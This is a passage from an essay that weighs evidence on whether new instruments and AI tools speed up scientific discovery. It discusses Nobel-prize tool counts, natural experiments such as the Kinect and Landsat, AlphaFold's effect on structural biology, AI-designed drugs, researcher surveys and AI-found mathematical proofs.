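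A more basic difficulty is that the claim comes close to being true by definition. Krauss counts a tool as new if somebody developed it recently and the discoverer was the first to apply it to the problem. Improvements to old tools count, as do new combinations of them and methods borrowed from other fields. Mathematics and statistics count too. Roger Penrose's 1965 proof about black holes involved no observation or experiment, but it qualifies because it used mathematics. An exception would have to be a discovery that used no mathematics or instruments, or only ones that somebody had already tried on the same question. It is hard to think of many major discoveries like that.

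Twenty-eight percent of the Nobel discoveries are themselves tools, so they involve a new tool by definition and can't be counterexamples. Likewise, about a quarter of Krauss's fields, such as X-ray crystallography and laser physics, are named after or built around their method.

### Has the delay really shrunk?

The delay between a new tool and a discovery depends on which tool one counts from. LIGO began searching for gravitational waves in 2002 and found nothing for years. Engineers then rebuilt it with much greater sensitivity, and it detected the waves almost as soon as they switched it back on. Krauss describes the discovery as coming in the same year as the improved detector, but counting from the first searches would give a delay of thirteen years. Similarly, the proof that a bacterium causes tuberculosis came about two and a half centuries after the microscope, but within months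 of Koch's new stain. Recent science is better documented, so it is probably easier to find a late improvement to count from for recent discoveries.

The measured delays could also shrink even if the true delays stayed the same. If the discoveries from any new tool were always spread evenly over the forty years after its invention, the true average delay would always be twenty years. Someone collecting the data in 2022 would see all the discoveries from a tool invented in 1950 and correctly find an average of twenty years. For a tool invented in 2002, they would see only the discoveries from its first twenty years, which have an average delay of ten. For a tool invented in 2010, the average would be six. This apparent fall from twenty to ten to six closely resembles Krauss's figures.

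This problem arises when the delays are grouped by the date of the tool. Grouping them by the date of the discovery avoids it but creates another. Nobel committees often wait decades to recognise a discovery, so a list that ends in 2022 includes discoveries made since 2000 only if they were recognised quickly. Committees may be quicker to recognise striking results from a conspicuous new machine.

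It is still plausible that the delays have become somewhat shorter. Biologists needed about twenty years to make good use of the electron microscope and two centuries to make good use of the light microscope. News of a method also travels much faster than it did in 1850, and companies now sell new instruments within a few years. But the figures of 30, 21, 10 and 6 years don't measure how much faster science has become.

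According to AcademicJobs, Krauss checked his results by accounting for differences between disciplines and regions, and the pattern held when he changed the cut-off for a short delay or looked only at people who worked alone. He also argues from before-and-after comparisons. For example, nobody could have seen a virus before the electron microscope. His checks make the pattern among successful discoveries more believable, and the before-and-after argument shows convincingly that some discoveries were impossible without a particular tool. But we can't tell from either how many more discoveries we would get from more tools.

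Reviews of the book appeared in *Nature*, *Scientometrics*, *Metascience* and the *Observer*. In *Nature*, Evans calls it "deeply researched" and uses it to argue that AI would be most useful for designing new instruments. Lutz Bornmann, who reviewed it in *Scientometrics*, also co-authored a study of methods papers with Krauss.

### Are more papers about methods?

That study, *The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science* (Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann, 2026), covers 3.1 million papers from 1980 to 2019 in the natural sciences, medicine, engineering and agriculture. It includes papers that hardly anyone cited, so it isn't limited to famous successes. The share of papers whose main contribution was a new method rose from about 20 percent to about 40 percent, and the rise was similar among highly cited and little-cited papers.

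Krauss and colleagues used a computer program to sort three million papers into methods papers and ordinary ones. To train it, they chose ten pairs of journals, each made up of a methods journal and a general journal in the same subject, such as the *Journal of Neuroscience Methods* and the *Journal of Neuroscience*. The program learned which words in titles and abstracts were typical of each kind, and then labelled 93.9 percent of papers from these journals correctly. The other published scores imply that it mistook only about 3 percent of ordinary papers for methods papers, which is far too few to produce a doubling.

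But the program may be less accurate on older or newer papers. Words such as "algorithm", "software" and "dataset" are typical of methods papers, but they have also become common in ordinary papers because nearly all scientists now use computers. A program that classifies papers by their vocabulary could therefore show a false rise in methods research. Some of the journals it was trained on are also recent, such as *Methods in Ecology and Evolution*, which began in 2010.

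The program and a human reader might also disagree on what a methods paper is. Krauss and colleagues gave the same task to OpenAI's language model GPT-5, which matched the journal labels only 58 percent of the time, or 64 percent after seeing some examples. They conclude that their own program is better, but the result could also mean that the kind of journal a paper appears in is a poor guide to what the paper contributes.

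Part of the rise in methods papers may also come from the database used to measure it. Among the most-cited papers, the share of methods papers grew by 0.11 percentage points a year before 1988 and by 3.42 points a year from 1988 to 1991. Krauss and colleagues credit cheap personal computers, digital instruments, statistical software and the early internet. However, their database, Web of Science, generally includes authors' abstracts only from 1991 onwards. They say they excluded papers without a title, abstract or date, and that these made up less than 3 percent, which is surprisingly few given the missing abstracts. If the program judged many older papers by their titles alone, it had fewer words by which to recognize methods papers and would have undercounted them. Their second database, Scopus, can't be used to check this because its coverage is good only from the mid-1990s.

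Papers about tools probably became much more common over forty years, since that would fit the spread of computing, but the size and date of the rise are uncertain. The rise is also weak evidence about whether research got faster. Scientists may be building more tools, or they may be publishing separate papers about tools they would once have described in a paragraph at the end of another paper.

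### Four natural experiments

To find out what a tool does, it would be best to give it to scientists at random. Simply comparing those who have it with those who don't is misleading, because the best-funded laboratories tend to get new equipment first. In a natural experiment, an outside event changes access for some researchers and not others. The usual estimate of the effect is

effect = (change among those who gained access) − (change among those who did not)

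If a group that adopts a tool goes from 2.0 to 3.0 papers a year and a similar group without it goes from 2.0 to 2.4, the tool's estimated effect is 0.6 papers a year. This assumes that without the tool, both groups would have changed by the same amount.

In November 2010 Microsoft launched the Kinect, a $150 sensor that let people control video games by moving their bodies. Hackers soon published software that connected it to ordinary computers. Until then, engineers had to write complicated programs to extract three-dimensional movement from camera images. Nobody in the field had planned for the Kinect, which did much of this work for them. Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories*, studied its effects on computer scientists and electrical engineers.

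People who already worked on motion sensing published more after the Kinect arrived, and moved into a wider range of topics, even though the device did work they specialised in. One adapted computer-vision techniques to diagnosing malaria and identifying tumours. The effects were larger for people from outside the area. A researcher who had worked on sound, for instance, began using audio and video together to detect seizures in infants. Outsiders also published more on subjects unrelated to motion sensing, perhaps because the Kinect had saved them time. Since researchers chose whether to take up the Kinect, some of those who did may have been about to change direction anyway.

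Teodoridis's earlier paper on the same event, *Understanding Team Knowledge Production*, found that teams had less need for motion-sensing specialists once the sensor was cheap. Specialists from other areas joined instead, usually by working with a generalist who knew a little about several fields.

BITNET, an early computer network, let American universities exchange email and files from 1981. *Restructuring Research* (2008), by Ajay Agrawal and Avi Goldfarb, used the dates on which universities joined and papers from seven engineering journals to show that connection raised collaboration between universities by about 40 percent on average. Middle-ranked universities gained most, largely by working more with top-ranked ones, especially those nearby. In 2010 Waverly Ding and colleagues reported a similar pattern among 3,114 life scientists. Those whose campus had BITNET published more and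 had more co-authors, and the benefits were greater for women and for scientists outside elite institutions. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the Kinect because universities chose when to join. A university that was becoming more ambitious might have both joined the network and sought more partners.

**Engineered mice.** In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled the patents on two kinds of genetically engineered mice. The OncoMouse readily develops cancer, and Cre-lox mice let researchers switch off a gene in one chosen tissue. DuPont restricted how scientists could share the mice and wanted rights over discoveries made with them. In 1998 and 1999 it signed agreements with the US National Institutes of Health that removed most of these restrictions for academic scientists. In *Of Mice and Academics* (2016), Fiona Murray and colleagues compared papers that had introduced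 these mice with papers that had introduced engineered mice not covered by the agreements. After the agreements, scientists cited the papers on DuPont's mice significantly more. The increase came mainly from studies that used the mice to pursue new lines of research.

The mice did not change, and scientists had known how to make them for years, so the experiment measures the effect of access to an existing tool.

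The American Landsat satellites have photographed the Earth's surface since 1972. After the government handed sales to a private company in the 1980s, a single image could cost more than $4,000. The price later fell, and since 2008 the images have been free. *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science* (2020), by Abhishek Nagaraj and two colleagues, examined the effects of cheaper access using about 24,000 papers by more than 34,000 authors. Researchers published more work based on the images, and its quality, judged largely by citations, rose. Scientists in poorer countries and at lower-ranked institutions benefited disproportionately. Newcomers tended to study neglected places near their homes, and they brought in new topics.

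Nagaraj also studied how the early images affected work outside science, in this case gold exploration, in *The Private Impact of Public Data* (2022). Clouds and technical faults delayed clear images of some regions by years, and the delays were unrelated to how much gold a region contained. Once a region had been mapped, the rate of significant gold discoveries there nearly doubled. The share made by small new companies rose from about 10 percent to 25 percent.

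| What changed | Effect on output | Who gained most | Effect on variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap motion sensor | More papers | Researchers from outside the area | More topics, further from earlier work |
| Computer network | About 40% more collaboration between universities | Middle-ranked universities | Not the focus of the study |
| Fewer restrictions on mice | More citations to the affected papers | Scientists taking up new lines of work | More new directions |
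| Cheaper satellite images | More papers, and more highly cited | Poorer countries and lower-ranked institutions | New places and topics |
| First clear satellite map | Nearly twice as many gold discoveries | Small new companies | Not the focus of the study |

### How far do these results go?

All five changes increased research activity, even though the tools were very different. In the studies that could compare groups of researchers, newcomers or the less privileged gained the most. This makes sense, because an elite laboratory could already pay $4,000 for an image or hire someone to write motion-tracking software. The evidence that a tool causes more research is much stronger in the natural experiments than in Krauss's count.

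These natural experiments still involve some selection. Economists study one when they can see that something changed, and people hack a sensor or negotiate over mice only when they expect these tools to be useful. Economists would therefore rarely study a tool that nobody wanted, so the results apply best to tools that researchers were already eager to use.

Most of the outcomes are also papers and citations. A paper on a new topic may be more valuable than another on an old topic, or it may just be easier to write. The gold study is the main exception, since a deposit is either there or not. But gold exploration is unusually well suited to new instruments, because a better picture of the ground is most of what an explorer needs to decide where to look. Maps of cancer mutations also changed what companies did, but mostly by leading to new trials of existing drugs.

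Another limitation is that these studies measure a difference between groups. Scientists have limited time and journals have limited space, so more papers on one topic can mean fewer on another. If an engineer who buys a Kinect writes two papers on movement and drops one on something else, movement research gains two papers but science gains only one. Furman and Teodoridis partly address this by counting all of a researcher's work. But no study of this kind can fully measure the effect on total output, because the comparison group may lose funding, readers or colleagues to the people with the new tool.

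Very large instruments are harder to study this way, because governments rarely build them unexpectedly. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific tools and Innovation*, instead compared 310,086 papers that used 88 big facilities, such as synchrotrons and neutron sources, with about 3 million papers by the same senior authors. The papers that used the facilities cited more unusual combinations of journals, a common measure of novelty, and drew on a wider range of disciplines. The difference was largest outside the physical sciences, for which most of these facilities were designed. This resembles the finding that outsiders gained most from the Kinect.

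Comparing scientists with themselves accounts for the possibility that better scientists get more machine time, but scientists may still bring their more unusual projects to the machine. Facilities choose among competing proposals, so a scientist with one routine idea and one daring idea would probably submit the daring one. Some of the extra novelty may therefore have been in the project before it reached the facility.

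### Are ideas getting harder to find?

If better tools speed up research, and scientists have had better tools every decade, one might expect each scientist to achieve more and more. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues found the opposite in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). For each field they calculated

research productivity = rate of progress / number of researchers

The best-known case of falling research productivity is computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip has grown by about 35 percent a year for decades, but the number of researchers needed to sustain that growth has risen too. The blog Slate Star Codex estimates, in round numbers, that if it took 1,000 scientists in 1971, it now takes 18,000, so the average scientist appears to be eighteen times less productive.

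Bloom and his colleagues found declines in research productivity in many other areas. American corn yields rose at a fairly steady rate between 1969 and 2009, while research on better seed grew more than twentyfold. In the US economy as a whole, research productivity has halved about every thirteen years since the 1930s. Eroom's law describes a similar decline in medicine. For cancer, however, the years of life saved per research paper or clinical trial rose until the mid-1980s before falling.

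The exact size of these declines is uncertain. Bloom and his colleagues mostly counted researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker, so a laboratory that spends more on machines appears to employ more people. The results also depend on measuring progress in percentages. Intel's first processor, in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, so a 35 percent increase would add about 800. On a chip with ten billion transistors, the same increase would add 3.5 billion. Measured by transistors added, each researcher now achieves far more. Percentages are a sensible choice for an economist, because incomes also grow in percentages, but they make it hard for any field to keep its productivity constant.

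Even if the declines are exactly as large as Bloom and his colleagues say, they are compatible with powerful tools. A simple model shows why. Suppose that

rate of progress = researchers × (quality of tools / difficulty of the remaining problems)

Research productivity is then the quality of tools divided by the difficulty of problems. It falls eighteenfold if tools stay the same and problems become 18 times harder, but also if tools become 100 times better and problems become 1,800 times harder. In the second case, scientists would have achieved only a hundredth as much without the new tools. The trend is the same in both cases, so we can't infer from it how much the tools helped.

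Thompson and colleagues roughly estimate that in BP's search for oil, the loss of easy sites outweighed the gains from faster computers. Someone who looked only at the success rate of BP's wells might have concluded that the computers were useless.

Chips are an even clearer case, because progress there would have largely stopped without better tools. Factories print circuits by projecting light through a pattern, and the wavelength of the light limits how fine the lines can be, much as it limits the detail a microscope can show. Manufacturers moved from visible and near-ultraviolet light to a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and in 2019 they began mass production at 13.5 nanometres. No number of engineers with the equipment of 1971 could have printed today's circuits. Research productivity fell eighteenfold in this same field, where many of the additional researchers were building the new instruments.

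New tools can also lower research productivity per scientist by attracting more people to a field. Suppose a hundred scientists make ten important findings a year. A cheap new instrument then draws in two hundred newcomers, and the field's output doubles to twenty findings a year, but findings per scientist fall by a third. The newcomers may be less experienced, or several may be chasing the same result. The studies of the Kinect and Landsat both found that cheaper tools brought people into a field, so this influx probably accounts for some of the decline, although nobody has measured how much.

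## Are AI tools speeding up science in the same way so far?

AI tools have already made many research tasks much cheaper or faster, as earlier instruments did. Their effect on findings is large in mathematics but modest in structural biology. Outside the laboratory, the clearest gain so far is in weather forecasting, while most drugs designed with AI are still in trials.

### What AlphaFold does

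AlphaFold is the closest match to an earlier instrument, because it does one well-defined job. It takes a protein's amino-acid sequence and predicts where the atoms will be. Since 1994 a regular contest has asked modellers to predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. The main score is

score = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids that the prediction places within 0.1 nanometres of their measured position, P₂ the percentage within 0.2, P₄ within 0.4 and P₈ within 0.8. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, report that the winners' average rarely passed 40 up to 2016. Google DeepMind's first AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018. AlphaFold 2 reached nearly 90 in 2020, about the level that the judges treat as equal to an experiment. By July 2022 the company had published free predictions for more than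 200 million proteins.

AlphaFold depends on two earlier instrument revolutions. One is cheap sequencing, which supplied the amino-acid sequences of related proteins from many species. When two amino acids touch in a folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only if the other changes to match, so the two tend to change together. AlphaFold uses these patterns to narrow down the protein's possible shapes.

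The other is crystallography. AlphaFold learned how sequences relate to shapes mainly from measured structures in the Protein Data Bank. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) points out that it also learned from its own most confident predictions. Measuring a structure costs about $100,000, so the roughly 170,000 in the archive by 2020 represent about $17 billion of laboratory work.

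A prediction can replace the whole experiment for a biologist who only needs the rough shape of a protein, but for a crystallographer who needs a precise structure, it replaces only the first guess at the phases. Crystallographers usually make that guess by taking the known structure of a related protein, having a computer rotate and shift it until it would produce roughly the measured spots, and using its phases. This generally requires a relative that shares at least 30 percent of the sequence. Before AlphaFold, this method produced just under half of the crystal structures with no detectable relative in the archive and over 90 percent of those with a close one. Hill and Stein found that the method's share of structures without a detectable relative then rose by 21 percentage points, and that by early 2024 more than half of the starting models for proteins without a close relative were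 AlphaFold predictions.

Yet the total number of measured structures hardly changed, probably because determining phases had stopped being the bottleneck for most proteins long before. Laboratories still have to make, purify and crystallise the protein, and a prediction does little to speed up those steps.

Structural biologists also still have reasons to measure protein structures. AlphaFold usually predicts a protein's default shape, while a drug designer may want to know its shape with a particular molecule attached. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about a hundred structures in which roughly a tenth of the amino acids that AlphaFold placed "very confidently" were in the wrong position. They also suggest that structural biologists may keep measuring because that is what they are trained to do.

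### What AlphaFold changed

Estimates of AlphaFold's effect depend on the comparison used. Hill and Stein counted all new structures before and after its release and found almost no difference. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, compared researchers whose work built on AlphaFold with others in structural biology, and found that the first group deposited 45 to 49 percent more measured structures. Mohnen and Gans compared proteins that AlphaFold predicts well with those it predicts badly, and estimate that having good predictions for a whole protein raised the number of new structures for it by 41 percent.

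All three results can be true if AlphaFold changed who measures structures, or which proteins they measure, more than it changed the total. Adopters may also have been more productive to begin with, which Ampudia Vicente and Richardson say they can't rule out. Yu (2026), in *The Impacts of AI at Scale*, found that highly cited scientists were twice as likely as less-cited ones to work AlphaFold 2 successfully into their research, and that the citation gap between the two groups widened. Outsiders and scientists at lower-ranked institutions had gained most from the Kinect and the Landsat images. AlphaFold is free too, but using it well seems to take knowledge that established laboratories already have.

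The adopters' other gains were smaller. Individual researchers published 2.5 percent more papers and laboratories 5.1 percent more, though the laboratory figure is only marginally significant. Patents were 22.6 to 34.2 percent more likely to cite work that built on AlphaFold than to cite other structural biology work. Other recent advances in the field, including some that don't use AI, came with similar increases in patent citations. By these measures, AlphaFold looks like a very good instrument, similar in kind to earlier ones.

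AlphaFold may have had a larger effect on biologists who use protein structures but don't measure them. When its predictions came out in July 2021, about 8 percent of the 570,000 proteins in a well-curated database had a measured structure. Hill and Stein compared research on those proteins with research on the rest, leaving out papers that reported structures. Research on the proteins without a measured structure grew 16 to 25 percent more over the following years, and the difference reached 35 to 40 percent by 2024. For example, Andrea Pauli's group had spent years trying to learn how a protein on zebrafish eggs recognises sperm. A prediction for a little-known sperm protein, Tmem81, led them to suspect that it works together with two other proteins, which they confirmed by experiment.

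This is good evidence that the predictions changed what people study, but the size of the effect is less certain. In 2024, only about 2 percent of the papers on proteins cited AlphaFold, which seems low for a tool that shifted research by a third. Many biologists probably use the predictions without citing them, as Hill and Stein suggest. Because the comparison is relative, part of the difference could also come from slower growth in research on the familiar proteins.

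Economists disagree about whether AlphaFold has led structural biologists to study less familiar proteins. Mohnen and Gans found that follow-up structures of proteins already in the archive rose by 64 percent for fully covered proteins, while first structures did not rise. Those first structures tended to be of proteins similar to known ones, and new kinds of fold became rarer. They worry that future AI systems will therefore learn from a narrower set of proteins. But Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, reach the opposite conclusion, and Ampudia Vicente and Richardson also found that adopters' structures were more unusual than average. Hill and Stein found that AlphaFold's average confidence in the proteins people chose to measure fell by only one point out of a hundred, which fits poorly with any large shift. All four groups used the same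 archive, so the disagreement probably comes from how they define novelty and which proteins or people they compare.

There is no sign yet that the predictions have moved drug research towards new targets. Hill and Stein looked at published tests of whether small molecules bind to a protein, an early step in finding a drug. They found no relative increase in these tests for proteins that had lacked a structure, though their estimate is imprecise and drug companies keep many of their tests secret. A structure doesn't show whether a protein matters in a disease, and biologists are still working that out for many of these proteins.

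According to Randolph's *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, Google DeepMind has since disbanded the team, which had largely achieved its goals. The database remains public, and researchers elsewhere are continuing the work.

### Drugs designed with AI

Companies also use AI to design drug molecules, which has made the early steps much faster. Santoro (2026), in an opinion article for ProMarket, reports that Insilico Medicine went from choosing a target to having a candidate ready for its first safety tests in about eighteen months, for about $2.6 million. That work traditionally took four to six years. If it falls from five years to one and a half, and trials and approval still take ten and a half, the total falls from 15.5 years to 12. Most of the wait remains, but the whole process becomes about 1.3 times as fast, which is a useful gain and much larger than sequencing alone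 could offer.

The success rates show a similar divide. Boston Consulting Group looked at about two dozen AI-discovered molecules that had reached trials. In phase I, the safety stage, 80 to 90 percent succeeded, compared with about half of drugs in general. In phase II, about 40 percent succeeded, a rate Santoro describes as ordinary.

Only ten molecules were counted in phase II, and four succeeded. BIO's rate for all drugs is 29 percent, but if AI-discovered drugs had the same true rate, four or more out of ten would still succeed about a third of the time by luck. The phase I result is stronger evidence, though companies may have chosen familiar targets that they already knew were fairly safe. If AI-discovered drugs keep succeeding at the same rate in phase I and match BIO's averages in the later stages, the share of drugs that get from phase I to the market would rise from about 8 to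 13 percent. Boston Consulting Group estimated that a drug's chance of reaching the market would roughly double.

The best-known result for a single drug comes from rentosertib, which Insilico developed for a disease that scars the lungs. AI helped choose its target and design the molecule. In a trial of 71 patients published in 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air after twelve weeks, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. But only 18 patients received that dose, so a larger trial could easily have a different result. Recursion, another prominent company, dropped its leading AI-discovered drug the same year, after early signs that it worked had faded.

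According to Santoro, no AI-discovered drug had won approval by mid-2026, and the first were only just reaching phase III. This depends on what counts as AI. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill owned by Takeda, met its main goals in two phase III trials that the company reported in December 2025. Chemists had designed the molecule largely with physics-based simulation, helped by machine learning. Its target was already well known, and another drug that acts on it was on sale, so earlier research had made the riskiest decision, the choice of target, much safer.

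AI has helped one approved treatment in a different way. In early 2020, researchers at BenevolentAI used the company's software to look for existing drugs that might help against COVID-19, and suggested the arthritis drug baricitinib. Trials later found that it reduced deaths, and US regulators approved it for this use in 2022. Like the extra trials that followed the cancer maps, this work put an old drug to a new use, so the treatment could reach patients within months.

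### Seven hours a week

General AI systems are harder to study than AlphaFold because scientists use them for so many things. The largest attempt so far is *AI in Science* by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. They analysed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, catalogued 2,690 specialised AI models and surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. Nearly half of those surveyed used AI every day. On average they reported saving just under seven hours a week, and they put most of that time back into research.

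If a scientist finishes forty hours of work in thirty-three, the speed-up is

40 / 33 ≈ 1.2

Time spent checking probably reduces this saving. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, quotes Codreanu as saying that 46 percent of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it checking what the AI produced. If the seven hours don't already account for this, a person in that group gains at most about five.

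The estimate of seven hours is also unreliable. The surveyed researchers came from online panels, which may attract frequent AI users, and people are bad at timing themselves. In an early 2025 experiment by the evaluation group METR, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. AI tools are far better now, so there is no reason to expect the same slowdown, but a survey still can't measure how much time scientists save.

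The answers about bottlenecks may be more reliable, since respondents were describing what had changed in their laboratory rather than estimating a number of hours. About 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years, and 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Nearly a quarter named physical experiments or data collection as the main constraint, as did about a third of those in the physical sciences and engineering (Gamble, 2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*). The bottleneck also moved for crystallographers when they began using synchrotrons.

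A longer list of hypotheses is still useful if scientists can choose well from it. Suppose a laboratory can test one idea a month, and its ratings of ideas have a correlation of 0.5 with how good they turn out to be. By the same arithmetic as for drug candidates, the idea it rates highest out of ten will on average be 0.5 × 1.54 = 0.77 standard deviations better than the average idea. With twenty to choose from, the figure is 0.93. Doubling the number of ideas therefore improves the average experiment a little, but the laboratory still runs only one a month. The calculation assumes that AI's ideas are as good as the scientists' own, and Codreanu told Gamble that the study did not look at their quality.

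Scientists use ChatGPT largely for reading and writing, which may be why so much of the gain comes before the experiment. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed OpenAI's records of over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academic scientists, and reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages. They also surveyed scientists who had signed up for ChatGPT's plan for researchers, and 98 percent expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. Because the respondents had already chosen to use ChatGPT, that number mostly shows how enthusiastic its users are.

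### More code, but not many more programs

Researchers can measure the effect of speeding up one step in software development, because developers leave public records of both their code and their finished programs. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match.

If we treat coding as a step that became 2.8 times as fast, we can use Amdahl's law to ask how large a share of the work it must have been:

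1 / ((1 − s) + s/2.8) = 1.3

This gives s ≈ 0.36. Coding would then have been a little over a third of the work of releasing a program, and the rest would have been tasks like deciding what to build, testing and fixing. Even if coding took no time, releases would be only 1.56 times as frequent. The fit is rough, because 180 percent is the top of the range and writing more code is not the same as writing the same code faster. Developers may also have put more into each release, but if releases had become much better, downloads would probably have risen more.

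### More papers on fewer topics

AI tools may be speeding up scientific publishing in a similar way. In a 2026 *Nature* study, Qianyue Hao and colleagues used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million papers described research involving AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations and became project leaders more than a year earlier. The sample goes back to 1980, so "AI" includes decades of older machine learning as well as chatbots.

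Scientists with more money, students and computing power are more likely to take up AI, so most of that threefold difference could have causes other than AI. Among AlphaFold users, the gain in papers was a few percent.

Hao and colleagues also mapped papers by how similar their content was, and found that research using AI covered about 5 percent less of the map than research that did not. The scientists who built on it also engaged with one another's work 22 percent less. Hao and colleagues think AI draws people towards questions that already have plenty of data. About half of the scientists in the Google survey likewise said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, although most also reported broader research agendas. A loss of 5 percent is small, and the conflicting results on AlphaFold suggest that it won't apply to every tool. The natural experiments with the Kinect and Landsat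 found more variety, so AI may be different in this respect. However, those studies also had better ways of separating cause from effect.

MIT has disavowed a widely cited 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, which reported that AI greatly increased discoveries at a materials laboratory, so the paper's findings can't be used as evidence.

The people who check papers are under visible strain. In October 2026 arXiv, a website where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before journals have reviewed them, limited each person to two submissions a month, which it called a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Times Higher Education reported that submissions rose again in October despite the limit, to 42,152. The number of findings has probably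 not doubled, though nobody has a good count, and the extra papers make it harder for readers to find the good ones.

### Why mathematics is different

AI has most clearly produced more findings in mathematics, including very important ones. In November 2026, AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out. Mathematicians had already proved many theorems by assuming the hypothesis, so those theorems now hold without that assumption.

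The main reason is that checking a proof can be almost free. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a mathematician or an AI system writes each step in a formal language, and a small program confirms that the step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Suppose each attempt at a proof has a chance p of being right. The chance that at least one of N independent attempts is right is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success, five thousand attempts give a 99.3 percent chance of at least one success. The computer discards the failures, so nobody has to read them. Testing five thousand ideas in a biology laboratory at $10,000 each would cost $50 million. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws the same contrast between mathematics, where a computer can often check an answer immediately, and biomedicine, where each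 test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer.

Easy checking wouldn't help if p were practically zero, as it was for the hardest problems until recently. Better AI models have raised it. The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which is about the limits of quantum computers, shows how short the whole process can now be. A system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence found the proof in November 2026, on the third day of a run. It came with a certificate from Lean, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, one of the two people the conjecture is named after, reported that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

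People still have to check that the formal statement in such a proof means what mathematicians intended, because Lean would accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Mathematicians also want to know why a result is true, and learning that from a long machine-written proof takes time. But these tasks take days or months, whereas finding a proof had often taken decades, so AI sped up the step that was limiting progress in mathematics.

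AI tools have produced much less in laboratory science so far. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes computer models of cells as a new frontier in 2025. The models' developers hope to predict how cells respond to drugs without laboratory experiments, but scientists still have to test the predictions on real cells. Robots can run some of these tests. However, James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who builds AI systems for research, told Hall that robots are mostly limited to certain chemistry experiments and that anything involving animals is much harder to automate.

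## How might AI differ from earlier instruments?

On 23 September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that a system of 950 Claude agents had discovered an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that researchers adapted to edit genes. According to MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026), AI companies now present such systems as discoverers rather than as tools like the microscope. Critics reply that new knowledge comes from people working with one another and with a growing collection of tools. CNN reported in October that nobody yet knew what the enzymes do.

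The pace of science depends more on how much of the work AI can do, and on whether it can speed up the steps that limited earlier instruments, than on who deserves the credit.

### Many tasks at once

A sequencer speeds up one task. In an essay from October 2024, Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, asks readers to think of future AI as "a virtual biologist who performs all the tasks biologists do", including designing experiments and directing robots or people to carry them out. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he has an interest in high expectations, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. If AI makes 80 percent of the work in a project infinitely fast and leaves the rest alone, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of

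1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5

Speeding up a single step of a project brings diminishing gains, whereas automating more of the steps brings increasing ones. If the automated steps take negligible time, automating 90 percent of the work makes the project ten times as fast, and automating 95 percent makes it twenty times as fast.

It is less clear that AI can reach 80 percent. Suppose that in the invented thirty-week study of antibiotic resistance, AI instantly did the reading, the comparison of sequences and half of the final sixteen weeks of writing and review. The study would still take nineteen weeks, making it 1.6 times as fast. If journals also reviewed the paper instantly, it would take eleven weeks and be 2.7 times as fast. To be five times as fast, the whole study would have to fit into six weeks, which is how long it takes just to put the mutation into ordinary bacteria and see what happens.

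AI systems can already plan experiments. *AI参与科研方式发生深刻变化* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report, describes a July 2026 test in which researchers asked a system called Biomni to design an experiment that inserts a short piece of DNA into a ring of bacterial DNA. Biomni chose the sequence, worked out how to assemble the pieces, planned how to grow the bacteria and explained how to check the result, but did none of the laboratory work. Ross King, a computational biologist at Cambridge, thinks such plans look complete but are often unreliable, and compares them to a soufflé recipe in the hands of an inexperienced cook.

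The best-known example of AI saving time comes from Imperial College London, where José Penadés and his team spent most of a decade working out how some bacteria spread antibiotic resistance between species. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) recounts that Penadés described the problem to the company's Co-Scientist system before publishing the answer. Within two days, the system returned five possible explanations, ranking the team's own first. But the team had spent much of that decade proving the explanation, which they would have had to do even with the AI's help. Tiago Costa, a microbiologist at Imperial, says that if a discovery is a 100-metre race, AI lets scientists start at the 30-metre mark. Taken literally, that would make discovery about 1.4 times as fast (1 / 0.7).

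If the argument from breadth is right, whole projects, from the first question to the confirmed result, should soon take a fraction of the time they used to. If only the reading and writing get faster and the total time barely changes, AI is having the same effect as earlier instruments. At present, hardly anyone could tell which is happening. In *AI acceleration of science*, Matthew Hurles (2026) asks scientists to recall their last three projects and say how long each type of task took. Hurles, who directs the Wellcome Sanger Institute, a large genomics centre near Cambridge, admits he has no idea what his own answers would be.

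### What fills the other 20 percent?

Hurles divides the bottlenecks ahead into physical ones, which better technology might remove, and psychological, social and institutional ones, which technology alone can't. He expects the worst problems where a task that AI has sped up feeds into one it hasn't. An early example is the flood of applications for jobs, doctoral places and grants, which people still have to read.

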